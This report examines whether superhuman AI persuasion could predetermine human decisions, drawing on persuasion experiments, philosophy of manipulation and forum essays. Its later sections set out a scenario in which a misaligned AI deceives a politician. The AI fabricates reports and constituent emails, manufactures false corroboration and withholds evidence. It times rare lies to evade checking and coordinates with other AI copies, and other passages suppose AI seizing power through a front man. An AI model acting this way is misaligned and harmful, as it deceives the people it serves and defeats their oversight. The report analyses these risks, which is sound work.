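# Whether superhuman persuasion could make human choices foregone conclusions

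## What it would take for a choice to be a foregone conclusion

Persuasion is the changing of beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication. Researchers now measure how persuasive large language models are. These AI systems, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, learn to produce language from enormous quantities of text. Superhuman persuasion means persuading clearly better than the best humans do. Burtell and Woodside (2023) warned in *Artificial Influence* that highly persuasive AI in wide use could contribute to people losing control of their own future. One writer goes further in the opening post of the forum thread *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?*, imagining an AI far more capable than any person or group and concluding that any "choice" humanity then faces "will be predetermined". Sceptics answer that people evolved to resist being misled and that mass persuasion has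 mostly had small effects. Before weighing the evidence, it helps to know what would count as a predetermined choice.

The forum essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes an AI that sets out to convince a busy politician that a trusted adviser is secretly working against them. In a version adapted for this report, a government minister must decide whether to dismiss a longtime adviser, and an AI system prepares her briefings and answers her questions. Over a few weeks she comes to believe that the adviser has been undermining her, and she signs the dismissal. Nobody threatened her, she had the legal authority to decide, and she read the papers first. But suppose the system had a goal in the matter, could predict which briefings would lead her to sign, and could as easily have chosen briefings that would have led her to keep him. Then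 whoever set the system's goal could have determined her decision, even though it was formally hers.

### The working definition

In this report, a choice is a foregone conclusion if a steering party can pick its outcome in advance and obtain it with near certainty, whichever outcome it picks and whatever the facts. The steering party may be a person, a firm, a government or an AI system with its own goals. Steering means causing someone, by any means short of force, to reach a belief or decision that someone else selected beforehand. The definition is original to this report. It is deliberately strict because weaker claims are easy to mistake for it. For example, an AI could persuade better than any human and shift millions of opinions slightly, but still be unable to determine the outcome of any given choice.

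Near certainty is the most straightforward of the definition's three conditions. If the AI's briefings raise the chance that the minister dismisses her adviser from 50 to 70 per cent, the AI has influenced her a good deal, but she might still keep him. There is no natural cut-off for near certainty, though 95 per cent seems a fair threshold. Even if each choice has that probability of going a party's way, a party that needs twenty independent choices gets all twenty only about 36 per cent of the time.

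The steering party must also have chosen the outcome. A dealer who sells someone the car they came in to buy has not steered them, however smooth the sales pitch. The blog post *levels of superpersuasion*, which ranks degrees of persuasive power, describes selling a car to someone who does not want one as borderline impossible. Unintended influence also fails this condition. Burtell and Woodside count any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs as AI persuasion, intended or not. One of their examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe in 2022, after conversations with the company's LaMDA model, that it was sentient. Google had not intended the model to persuade him of this.

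Finally, the steering party must succeed whatever the facts and whoever argues the other side. An AI could surely convince almost anyone in five minutes that 2 + 2 = 4. *Levels of superpersuasion* compares this with convincing the same person to kill their own grandmother. Convincing someone of the arithmetic is not evidence of control, because the claim is true and anyone can check it. In the minister's case, the adviser may have messages that prove his loyalty, colleagues who speak up for him, and his own AI to help him answer. If any of these would have saved him, the steering party did not control the outcome.

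The definition applies to one choice at a time. The scale in the blog post runs from persuasion weaker than a good salesman's, through that of the most charismatic leaders in history, up to "arbitrary behavioural control", where the right noise makes a listener pick up an axe. Its author would be surprised if persuasion could go beyond the charismatic leader's level, tailored to each person and applied to a great many people at once. A choice can be a foregone conclusion without persuasion from the top of that scale. A system that could not induce a murder might still be able to determine whether a tired official approves or rejects a routine contract, because the official checks nothing.

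### How researchers measure persuasion

Experiments on AI persuasion mostly report averages. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 76,977 participants in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with statements of political opinion from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers told the model which stance to argue for. The persuasive effect is the difference between these participants' average opinion at the end and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The effect was 8.3 points when the researchers told the models only to be as persuasive as they could, and 10.6 points when they told them to concentrate on facts and evidence.

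The control group is needed because people's ratings can change even when nobody has argued with them. If the average rating rises from 40 to 52 among people who talked with the persuader and from 40 to 42 in the control group, the persuader's effect is 10 points, not 12.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, refined the method. They averaged three ratings for each stance and adjusted for each person's starting attitude. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject, so that both groups had spent time in conversation. The AI's effect on this measure was about 13.9 points. In a separate experiment, they recorded how much of a £1 bonus people gave to charity after the conversation. Giving money is closer to making a decision than rating a stance is, though the sum was small.

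This kind of average is useful for comparing persuaders, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone's choice was settled in advance. The invented cases below show why. Each row follows ten people whose ratings shift by exactly 10 points on average, and a rating above 50 counts as a yes.

| Before | After | Average shift | People who went from no to yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten at 20 | All ten at 30 | 10 | 0 |
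| All ten at 0 | One at 100, nine still at 0 | 10 | 1 |
| All ten at 40 | Five at 70, five at 30 | 10 | 5 |
| All ten at 45 | All ten at 55 | 10 | 10 |

An average shift of 10 points can describe very different outcomes. People who move from 20 to 30 are less opposed, but they still say no. Where one person in ten moves the full 100 points, the persuader has completely won over that person and had no effect on the other nine. Where the ten split, the persuader has won over five people and pushed five further away. Only the group that started undecided changes its answer as a whole, and its members needed to move the least. Someone who wants a yes from a particular minister needs to know which of these cases applies to her, and the average doesn't show that.

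The share of people who end up on the side the persuader chose is more telling than the average shift in opinion. In the 2026 experiments, 48 per cent of those who began opposed and talked with an AI ended up on that side, though some might have switched anyway. That is striking for one conversation but well short of near certainty. Small average shifts can still decide a close vote, but that only requires persuading enough people, no matter which ones.

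### Predictable choices and lost ones

A competent mathematician who is shown a sound proof will accept the theorem. Anyone who knows her could have predicted this, and whoever gave her the proof may have badly wanted her to accept it. She has still lost nothing, because if the proof had contained a hole, she would very likely have found it and refused.

The forum writer who called human choices predetermined treated prediction and control as the same thing, and several people who replied distinguished them. One pointed out that in a deterministic universe every choice is already predetermined in the technical sense, with or without AI. On this view the worry is tampering, and a designer could in principle build an AI that is able to manipulate people but has no goal of doing so. Another observed that an AI that can predict exactly what somebody will decide need not act on the prediction.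 The original writer still asked what it would mean to leave humans in control if a system is clever enough to find some way, without open coercion, to get them to ask it for anything at all.

That question is most pressing for an adviser, who has to present the facts in some way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses a surgeon who can describe the same operation by its 90 per cent survival rate or its 10 per cent fatality rate. Some evidence suggests that patients more often choose surgery when they hear about survival. Since the surgeon must mention one figure first, some writers argue that choosing the order deliberately is not manipulative. The entry offers a counterexample. A man on a packed train cannot help bumping into people, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

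An AI adviser with superb foresight would be in the surgeon's position on every question. But it could use that foresight to choose the outcome only for people whose decisions depend on the framing. If a patient notices that both figures express the same fact and bases her decision on that fact, the surgeon can't change her choice by switching figures, even if the surgeon can predict it well.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

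How a person is influenced therefore matters, as well as how reliably. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, defines persuasion as influencing someone by appealing to their thinking, in a way they can at least in principle resist. It distinguishes rational persuasion, which works openly through evidence and sound argument, from manipulation, which works covertly by exploiting weaknesses in how a person decides. Deception is manipulation through false beliefs. People who change their minds through rational persuasion understand why and can stand by the change, whereas people who discover they were manipulated feel "played".

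Jones and Bergen concede that there may be no clear line between the two, and give the selective use of facts as an example. This makes the minister's case hard to classify. Every document in her folder may be genuine, and her inferences careful and reasonable, even though the system left out the messages in which the adviser defended her.

Philosophers have found manipulation hard to define for related reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups most accounts into three families, which treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. Each has trouble with ordinary cases. For instance, nagging and guilt trips are not hidden from their targets, and dressing up for an interview sways people by non-rational means without seeming manipulative. Moti Gorin's account, which fits the minister's folder better, defines manipulation as influence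 that "deliberately fails to track reasons" and allows that the target may reason perfectly well throughout. Massimo Renzo likewise holds that the manipulator exploits a person's ability to respond to reasons in order to make them fall short. The entry objects that such views leave open which reasons count. In the minister's case this is fairly clear, since her decision should depend on whether the adviser was actually disloyal.

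### Choices that respond to reasons

Compatibilists have a well-developed theory of what it takes for a choice to respond to reasons. They hold that people can act freely and be morally responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* distinguishes the question of freedom from that of responsibility, though much of the recent debate is about responsibility. The encyclopedia's *Compatibilism* describes the version of the theory that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. They look at the process that produced the action, which they call its mechanism, and ask how it would have behaved had the reasons been different.

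The encyclopedia gives the example of Matilda, who is waltzing and enjoying it immensely. She would not stop for $100, but she needs money and would stop for $1,000. If she would also stop for larger sums and for other incentives of similar weight, her conduct responds to reasons in a sane and stable pattern. If she would stop for exactly $1,000 and for no other sum, not even $1,001, her conduct lacks that pattern. The pattern may have gaps. Matilda might hear that her mother is badly hurt, admit that she ought to go, and carry on dancing. Fischer and Ravizza require that a person can recognise and act on a coherent range of reasons, some of them moral, but not that she always does as she should.

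They add a condition of ownership to deal with a group of awkward cases. A person must see her actions as making a difference in the world and accept that others may fairly praise or blame her for them. She must also have come to this view of herself in an appropriate way, without brainwashing or trickery.

The best-known manipulation cases come from Derk Pereboom, who argues that determinism and moral responsibility are incompatible. In his first case, neuroscientists control a man's brain from moment to moment, so that he reasons selfishly and decides to commit a murder. Pereboom says the man meets compatibilists' conditions for responsibility but is plainly not responsible. In the second case, the scientists program him long in advance and then leave him alone. In the third, strict indoctrination in childhood makes him reason selfishly. In the fourth, he has an ordinary upbringing in a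 deterministic world, with no manipulators. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between each case and the next, and concludes that the man is not responsible in any of them.

Alfred Mele, who takes no side on whether compatibilism is true, gives two more examples. In the first, Ann has certain values because of the life she has led. Beth used to be nothing like her, but was brainwashed overnight into having the same values. They are now nearly identical, yet Beth does not seem to act as freely as Ann, so how a person came to have her values appears to matter. Mele suggests that a person's values are her own unless she acquired them by means that bypassed her capacity to assess them. The second example raises a problem for that suggestion. In a deterministic world, a goddess named Diana assembles a zygote, knowing that it will grow into a man named Ernie who will perform the act she has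 in mind thirty years later. Nobody ever tampers with Ernie, and his capacity to assess his values is intact. Bernie is just like Ernie and does the same thing, but no Diana created him. If Ernie is not free, it is hard to explain why Bernie is.

Compatibilists have mostly answered by accepting the uncomfortable conclusion that a manipulated person can be responsible. Harry Frankfurt held that if a manipulator gives a person a whole new character, the person is responsible for what follows from it, since circumstances beyond our control shape all of us. Fischer has granted that the men in Pereboom's first three cases are responsible but denied that they are to blame.

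These cases involve rewriting a whole mind, and philosophers have done little to connect them with everyday manipulation. They still show two ways to steer a person who responds well to reasons. One is to control the evidence that reaches her, as with the minister's folder. The other is to change her values beforehand, so that she later responds faultlessly to reasons she has been taught to care about. Mele's condition covers overnight changes in values. Its implications are less clear for an AI companion that shifts someone's values over several years of friendly conversation, when the person could have objected at any point and never did.

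### Could the steering party have had the opposite?

We can judge the minister's case without settling the dispute over determinism. Ernie and Bernie may be equally responsible or equally unfree, but Diana could have produced a different act by making a different zygote, and nobody had that power over what Bernie did. This difference suggests a practical test, which is to ask whether the person would have been led to the opposite conclusion if the steering party had wanted it.

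Whoever gave the mathematician the proof could not have made her reject the theorem even if they had wanted to, because there was no sound argument against it. For the minister, consider four versions of events, in which the adviser is loyal or disloyal and the AI's goal is to have him dismissed or kept. If she dismisses him in both versions where he is disloyal and in neither of the others, her decision follows the facts. If she dismisses him in both versions where that is the AI's goal and in neither of the others, her decision was a foregone conclusion. She might also keep him in all four out of stubbornness, which would make her predictable but impossible to steer. Real people will show a mix of these patterns. An official may follow the evidence when it is clear and the AI when it is not, in which case the AI can determine only the decisions where the evidence is unclear.

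The test is whether another party could steer the choice, even if it never does. An AI that could bring the minister to either conclusion, but takes care to give her a fair picture, has not steered her. Even so, her independence would depend on the AI's restraint and on that of anyone able to change its goals.

No one can rerun a single decision with the persuader's wishes reversed, but experimenters can do something close to it with many people by randomly choosing which conclusion the AI argues for. The 13.9-point effect does not show how far the same AI could have moved the same people the other way, because it comes from ten fixed policy stances. Hackenburg and colleagues had champion debaters pick the stances they expected to argue most persuasively, to give the human side its best chance. Suppose that 70 people in 100 say yes when an AI argues for yes, and 40 in 100 say yes when it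 argues for no. Then at least 30 in every 100 would have given whichever answer the AI argued for. For a foregone conclusion, the two figures would have to be close to 100 and 0.

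## The case that a capable enough AI could talk most people into most things

Some people who build AI expect it to become extraordinarily persuasive. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted in October 2023 that AI would achieve superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", as Lee (2023) reported in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, wrote in October 2026 that many people would "get one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences" and that he might be one of them. In video games, to one-shot an opponent is to win with a single blow. Musk did not define the word or give an example, as EconoTimes noted in *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (2026). *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes both posts to show that the worry reaches the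 top of the industry, but neither man gave an argument in his post. Two years after his prediction, Altman was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover, according to the introduction to his Conversations with Tyler podcast interview, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

Even superhuman persuasion could fail with most people. If the best human persuader can get 30 people in 100 to make a sacrifice, an AI that gets 40 to make it is already superhuman. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which set out how the company would track dangerous abilities in its models, rated a model's persuasion "medium" if it matched typical human writing, such as a newspaper op-ed; "high" if it matched a "country-wide change agent"; and "critical" if it could get "almost anyone" to act on a belief that went against their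 natural interest. The framework had no separate level for an AI that beat every human persuader but failed with half its targets. Even the critical level did not require the AI to be able to get the same people to do the opposite just as easily.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework in April 2025, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested to Fortune (2025) that the company might now treat persuasion as a wider societal and regulatory issue. A critic in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected that OpenAI was worried only about "mundane and reversible" harms, and that the threat would not stay that way.

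Proponents differ on how much they think a persuasive AI could do. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, the source of the minister's story, predicts that a powerful AI could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", such as turning against a trusted adviser, but doubts that it could make them believe that 1 + 1 = 3. This version of the view is the most worth testing, because that much persuasive power would be enough to settle many real decisions.

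### Combining the best human persuaders

The simplest argument starts from people who already seem unusually persuasive. Some salespeople, politicians and cult leaders talk people into things they would once have found unthinkable. Each of them fails to persuade most listeners, but perhaps most people would yield to somebody. An AI that had learned all of their styles, and could tell which one suited each listener, would then outdo every one of them. Beth Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, which draws heavily on Carl Shulman's ideas, treats the most charismatic humans as a lower bound on what is possible, given plenty of time with a target and information about that person. She also mentions the role-played AI-box games, in which the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI trying to talk someone into releasing it, but cautions that the set-up may not carry over to other situations.

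How much an AI would gain by combining many persuaders' styles depends on whether different persuaders win over different people. Suppose ten persuaders each win over 20 people in 100. If yielding to one makes a person no more or less likely to yield to another, about 89 people in 100 will yield to at least one of the ten. If the same 20 people yield to all of them, an AI with all ten styles will still persuade only 20. We can't learn which case is closer to the truth from stories about famous persuaders, because they rarely record who wasn't persuaded.

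Sceptics suspect that much of what looks like skill at persuasion is selection. They argue that, beyond a fairly low level of skill, salespeople do well by finding the right customers and making many attempts, and hypnotists do well with people who want to be hypnotised. An AI could be good at finding receptive people and approaching many of them. That would help if it needed a thousand recruits from a population of millions, but not if it needed a particular minister to sign a particular paper.

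The same dispute arises over political leaders. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could take over a country by backing a human front man, since Hitler, Lenin and Bonaparte all took one without any AI. The usual reply is that such people were in the right place at the right time. Few politicians have risen from nothing more than once or in more than one kind of society, so it is hard to separate their talent from their luck. The paper grants that luck plays a part but argues that skill does too, because a conscious, ruthless desire for power is rare in the general population and much less rare among dictators. An AI could also back many candidates at once and give more support to those who made progress. That answers the point about luck if the AI would accept power in any country. If it wanted a certain outcome in a certain country by a certain date, most of its candidates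 would be no use to it.

A further reply is that persuasion may have a low ceiling. A bright child soon learns to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and more intelligence doesn't help after that, whereas some chess players are vastly better than almost everyone else. Sceptics think persuasion is closer to noughts and crosses. Whether a person says yes depends on their mood, what else happened that day and what their friends think, and people push back when they notice that someone is trying to persuade them. Believers answer that this describes speeches and advertisements, which have to suit a whole crowd. In a private conversation, part of what seems random is only unknown to the persuader, and an AI that has read years of someone's messages would know more. Most people also have conflicting desires that a persuader can appeal to.

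Analogies can't settle this question for either side. Even if persuasion has as much room for skill as chess, that wouldn't make its results as reliable. A strong chess program beats a human almost every time partly because the human has to move and can only make legal moves. Someone listening to a persuader can change the subject, call a friend or end the conversation.

### Persuasion as an optimisation problem

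The most mechanical argument does not depend on charisma. As a commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* roughly describes it, a persuader would build a model that predicts how the target would respond to a message, test many messages on it, and send the one that works best. If there were too little information about one person, the persuader would sort people into types and learn which arguments work on each type. An AI could repeat the process after every reply, adjusting each message to the target's response to the last one.

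An AI has already done something like this in Diplomacy, a game in which seven players compete for territory and negotiate in private. In 2022 researchers at Meta built a system called Cicero that predicted what the other players intended and wrote its messages accordingly. Burtell and Woodside describe how it came first in an eight-game online tournament against 21 people, who learned only afterwards that they had been playing an AI. Diplomacy players expect to be lied to, which makes them harder to persuade. But these players had come to negotiate, and the game gave everyone a known goal and a short list of possible moves.

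How well the method could work outside a game depends mostly on how accurately the model predicts each message's effect. The invented figures below show how much further the chosen message would move a given person, on average, than a typical one. They assume that the effects of different messages on that person follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points on a 100-point scale. The poor model's predictions have a correlation of only 0.3 with the true effects.

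| Messages tried on the model | Extra points, perfect model | Extra points, poor model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 24.3 | 7.3 |

Trying a million messages on the poor model of a person gains slightly less than trying ten on the perfect one. Computing power makes it easy to write and test more messages, but each further gain takes many times more messages than the last. The argument therefore assumes that an AI could come to know a person very well, which its proponents have mostly taken for granted so far.

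Another commenter in the same discussion doubts that persuasion is mainly a matter of choosing the right words. Charles Manson controlled his followers with drugs and power games. Daryl Davis got people to leave the Ku Klux Klan, and the commenter suspects he did it less by argument than by making their beliefs uncomfortable to hold. The same sentence has a different effect when it comes from a large, frightening man, a small child or a machine. Still, the commenter admits having no argument against simulating a person, trying things out and doing more of what works.

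### Where would the practice come from?

Sceptics think that today's AI systems get the wrong kind of experience to build a good model of a person. Language models learn about people chiefly by reading what they have written. This teaches a model to predict what someone is likely to say next, but much less about what would happen if it tried to change that person's life. To give the model practice at that, a developer would have to let it try to influence simulated or real people.

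An AI can easily practise on simulated people, but it may learn to persuade only the simulation. A similar problem arose in Diplomacy. Burtell and Woodside describe an earlier agent that learned a version of the game without messages entirely by playing against itself. It surpassed human performance in a two-player version but did extremely badly in the full game alongside programs that had learned from human play, because people did not behave like the opponents it had practised on.

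Using real people is more expensive, but could still be affordable. Barnes estimates that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for about 30 million ten-minute chats with an AI, each followed by a report of their opinions. Companies with many users could learn from ordinary conversations without paying anyone. She worries more about the quality of the data. People can easily be asked what they think right after a conversation, but they may not mean what they say, and they may have changed their minds back a week later. An AI trained on those answers would become good at getting people to say that they agree. Training it to change what people do months later would need data that is slower to collect and scarcer, although she expects follow-up surveys and regular contact with AI companions to make collecting it easier.

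### Advantages that no human has

An AI also differs from a human persuader in ways that have little to do with skill. Burtell and Woodside compare its ability to draft many replies and pick one to having a team of speechwriters for every sentence. It does not get tired or lose patience, which they think could make it effective in long police interrogations, or with people whom others find difficult to talk to. A doctor who wants a patient to exercise may see them once every few months, while an AI could raise the subject as often as was useful and draw on what had worked with all its other patients. An AI can also take on a role, and someone talking to a model that presents itself as a mental health professional may give its advice too much weight.

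They also list disadvantages. In 2023 they thought the lack of a body would hold AI back, because people judge whom to trust partly by gesture and tone of voice. AI systems can now generate speech and video, so that handicap has shrunk. They also noted that an AI has no experience of its own to draw on, and that a restaurant review means less from a writer who can't taste the food. Many people distrust new technology or the companies behind it, although some trust machines more than they trust people. It was also unclear whether people would conform to an AI's views in private as they do to the views of those around them.

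Burtell and Woodside also think AI systems have an advantage because they do not worry about their reputations as people do. The companies that run them do worry. Altman told Conversations with Tyler that if ChatGPT took payment to recommend a worse hotel over a better one, it would probably be "catastrophic" for its relationship with the user. An anonymous chatbot has no such relationship to lose, but users also have no established trust in it. People do trust an AI that most of them rely on, but its owner has a good deal to lose if they catch it misleading them.

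The standard reply to these arguments is that evolution has already made humans good at persuasion. For as long as people have lived in groups, those who could win others over have had more allies and more children, while nobody's survival depended on proving theorems. One commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* therefore expected AI to surpass humans in mathematics long before persuasion, but doubted this reasoning because language models already seemed fairly persuasive. Evolution could also only improve what one person can do with one brain and one voice. It could not produce a speaker who talks to a million people separately and remembers every conversation. Barnes adds that evolution will have favoured people who were hard to manipulate as well as people who were good at manipulating, so she doubts that many easy tricks are left to find.

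### Bribes, threats and lies

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "persuasion". People tend to think it means talk, and find it incredible that talk alone could get anyone to do anything. Many who take the danger seriously also have bribery, blackmail and fraud in mind. Jones and Bergen point out that people or AIs told to change someone's opinion are likely to mix honest argument with manipulation. All of these count as steering because they stop short of force.

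Bribes, threats and faked evidence would clearly let an AI achieve more than it could by argument alone. Someone who would never be argued into leaking a password might sell it for a million dollars. An AI that had read a person's private messages would know what they were ashamed of and whom they wanted to protect. It could also fabricate evidence. Barnes suggests that a fake video might sway people even if they knew it could be fake, though she notes that faked photographs have long existed without doing too much harm.

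*My brush with superhuman persuasion* describes a test of the cruder methods by a newsletter writer for Manifold, a website where people bet play money on predictions. The writer opened a market on whether users could persuade them to settle it as a "yes". They promised to try very hard to settle it as a "no", and ruled out violence and other crimes. A couple of hundred traders joined in. Some threatened bad ratings, and one threatened to cut off his own toes. The writer had privately put the chance of holding out at about 80 per cent, but gave in at the end of the month. By then users had pledged about $4,000 to charity, and one man had sent daily messages, met the writer in person and explained that he had a bet on the result with his son.

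This example involved one person and a trivial decision, and no AI was trying to win. A reader complained that the author had just named a low price. A more useful observation was that persuasion is "thermostatic", meaning that the harder one side pushed, the harder the other pushed back, and each side could offer any bribe the other could. The same reader replied that peer pressure works the other way, since each person who joins in makes the next more likely to. Both patterns occur in ordinary life. A bribe or a threat comes closest to settling a choice when the other side does not know about it or cannot match it.

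The author also wondered whether an AI that wins with money given to it by its makers has persuaded anyone. This hardly affects whether the choice was a foregone conclusion, because the person has still done what someone else picked in advance. It does matter for forecasting, because if the bribe is what gets people to agree, the AI is limited by its budget, and greater intelligence helps mainly by working out how much each person would accept.

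### What would count as success

Unlike most people who believe this, Barnes has written down what a highly persuasive AI would have to do. In her test for "highly competent persuasion", a person from a present-day industrialised society learns beforehand that their partner is an AI with a simulated avatar, which may lie, manipulate or show them convincing faked pictures and footage. The conversation lasts as long as the person wants. The AI passes if there is about a 50% chance that they come away trusting it more than other sources of information and, for the next few days, would choose it over those sources unless some other system persuaded them otherwise.

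She gives two tests for "moderately competent persuasion", and again puts the probability of each at about one half. In the first, a person can talk freely to a companion designed for them, and after some months they have formed an emotional bond with it and want to carry on. It influences their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would, and whoever controls the companion fully controls which opinions it conveys. In the second, a personal assistant is reliably right about everyday matters the user can check. The user therefore asks its advice on matters they can't check, expects it to know better than their friends, lets it filter much of the information they receive, and becomes locked in to the product.

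Even an AI that passed the hardest of these tests would fall well short of making choices foregone conclusions. It would fail with about half the people it talked to. Those it won over would trust it, but they might still refuse a particular request, and a rival system could win them back within days. Barnes sets the bar at trust because the AI need not persuade anyone permanently. It only has to bring them back for another conversation before the effect of the last one wears off. She also notes that people with certain brain injuries or illnesses can be completely convinced of plainly false things, such as that impostors have replaced their families. Deliberately inducing a particular belief seems much harder. She speculates that beliefs about whom to trust may be easier to manipulate than most, which might be part of how cults work.

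She also gave modest odds, putting highly competent persuasion at 15 per cent and the companion and the assistant at 30 per cent each. These were the chances that about $100 million of dedicated effort could produce each one at least a year before AI became capable of long-term strategic planning. She called them "very made-up numbers". The estimates concern timing, so someone could accept them and still believe such persuasion will eventually be possible.

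A year earlier, *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) had opened with a more frightening prospect, quoted from the forum writer Wei Dai, of a system that could produce the most convincing arguments for any conclusion and any audience. If those arguments worked on nearly everyone, whoever used the system could decide which answer people reached, which is the power a foregone conclusion requires. Kokotajlo labelled his post as speculation and expected much less. He thought persuasion tools would probably improve gradually and slowly, defences would improve too, and society would become somewhat worse at working out what is true.

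## The case that trust and dependence, more than argument, would settle choices

Some people who worry about persuasive AI think it would seldom need good arguments, unlike the system Wei Dai imagined, which would win people over with the most convincing arguments possible. People take most of what they know from sources they trust and don't check, and a capable AI adviser could become the source a person trusts most. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, the 2026 essay behind the minister's story, describes how this might work and argues that people go wrong by picturing a salesman. Customers know a salesman wants something from them, so they are on their guard. Someone with an excellent adviser has good reason to believe it, and might never notice that one of its claims was false.

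The author has run tabletop exercises based on AI 2027, a well-known forecast of very rapid AI progress. At one point the players must decide how persuasive AI has become. By then it outperforms people at every remote job and has made AI research a hundred times faster. The author thinks most players underestimate how persuasive it would be, and the essay is about AI that capable.

### A month of false evidence

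In the essay's scenario, an AI wants a busy politician to believe that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. It has earned the politician's trust by being right. It once raised concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the politician dismissed them. The state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs, and the politician's approval rating collapsed. The AI then spent hours helping limit the damage. After that, the politician listened when the AI objected.

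Now the AI reports, in its usual helpful tone, that the adviser is disloyal. Over the next month the politician hears similar things from elsewhere. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work and is leaving much of his job to his own AI. The politician reads a think tank report, fabricated by an AI, with compelling graphs that make the adviser's foreign policy advice look consistently misguided. A flood of emails arrives, apparently from constituents, demanding action on the issue the adviser said to ignore. Some are real and some are synthetic, and algorithms have amplified all of them. When the politician asks for the evidence in the adviser's favour, the AI supplies the weakest arguments available.

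The politician might agonise over what to do, remember times when the AI was wrong, and side with it anyway because no other adviser has proved as capable. The author expects the choice to be less dramatic in many cases. The politician never suspects a lie, because the AI has made many surprising claims that turned out to be true and six other sources seem to confirm this one, though all six trace back in some way to the same AI.

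The author deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions. The AI is trying hard to spread particular falsehoods, either because someone, such as a foreign state, has corrupted its training or because it seeks power for itself. Developers can't easily train this out of it, different AIs help one another deceive, and nobody has taken precautions. Even then, the author claims only that the AI could make people believe "slightly crazy" things, not anything as absurd as 1 + 1 = 3, and doubts that it would need more extreme beliefs to get what it wants.

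### Why a careful person might not check

The politician in this story is being reasonable, because it usually makes sense to believe an adviser that is right 99 times in 100 without checking. Checking takes time and nearly always confirms the advice. The personal assistant in Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* gains its influence in the same way.

An AI could exploit this by lying rarely. Suppose it gives a politician 1,000 pieces of advice, and she checks one in twenty at random, thoroughly enough to expose any lie. If one piece is a lie, she has a 5 per cent chance of catching it. If twenty are lies, she has about a 64 per cent chance of catching at least one, and after that she will probably check a lot more. An AI that relies on trust therefore does best if it saves its lies for a few decisions that matter. She could improve her chances by checking the most important advice first, but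 only if she can tell which advice that is.

Officials have already acted on false AI output that nobody designed to mislead them. One reader of the essay pointed to a case from January 2026, in which British police had banned Israeli fans from a football match. The police had cited an earlier visit to Britain by the Israeli team, but an AI had made up the visit. The error came to light and the chief constable apologised, but the ban was a national controversy, and few official decisions get that much scrutiny.

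It is less clear whether people lower their guard simply because they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some were told they were talking to a person and others that they were talking to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's starting view. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many people in pilot studies saw little point in trying to change an AI's mind, because they thought it had no real opinions or had fixed ones, so trust doesn't seem to have been the reason.

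In an experiment reported by Tech Policy Press, people discussed false or unsupported beliefs with ChatGPT after researchers told them they would be talking to a human expert, to ChatGPT or to a layperson. The conversations reduced their certainty and, unlike in the other experiment, the label did not appear to matter. The topics may explain the different results, since people might not bother to defend a preference for morning exercise. Neither experiment tests the essay's main claim, which is about trust that an adviser earns over months of good advice and that a label can't reproduce.

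### Six sources that are really one

False corroboration does more than add to the volume of evidence. Suppose the politician initially sees a 1 per cent chance that the adviser is disloyal, and each of the six reports seems three times as likely to appear if he is disloyal as if he is loyal. The table shows how her conclusion should depend on where the reports come from.

| Where the six reports come from | Chance that he is disloyal |
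|---|---|
| Six independent sources | 88% |
| One honest source, repeated six times | 3% |
| An AI that would have produced them whether or not he was loyal | 1% |

She is in the bottom row but thinks she is in the top one. She may reason perfectly from the reports, but she is wrong about how they came to exist. To discover her mistake, she would have to trace each report to its origin, which is difficult when her staff, the think tank and her constituents all use AI to write.

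The essay recommends that governments avoid large shared memory banks, because a single AI would find it harder to influence everyone around a politician if its many copies could not share a memory. The copies might still coordinate through shared documents. If they all had the same corrupted training, they might also push in the same direction without coordinating.

The AI also controls much of what the politician reads. Someone has to choose which letters, articles and reports reach a busy person, and the author expects AI to do more of this. As with the minister's folder, the AI could mislead her without stating anything false. If a journalist published a defence of the adviser, the AI could omit it or summarise it unfairly. If somebody harmed by her decision came to her office to object, she would weigh that one argument against the many she had already seen.

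The author doubts that the truth would win out, and cites the tobacco executives who long said that smoking was safe. But those executives had a strong financial interest in the claim. A politician gains nothing by wrongly losing a good adviser, so she has more reason to want the truth. The author replies that an AI can present almost any request as good for her constituents and her re-election.

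### The price of opting out

A politician who worried about this could rely less on AI. The author expects that politician to fall behind rivals who trust their AI, because distrust slows people down.

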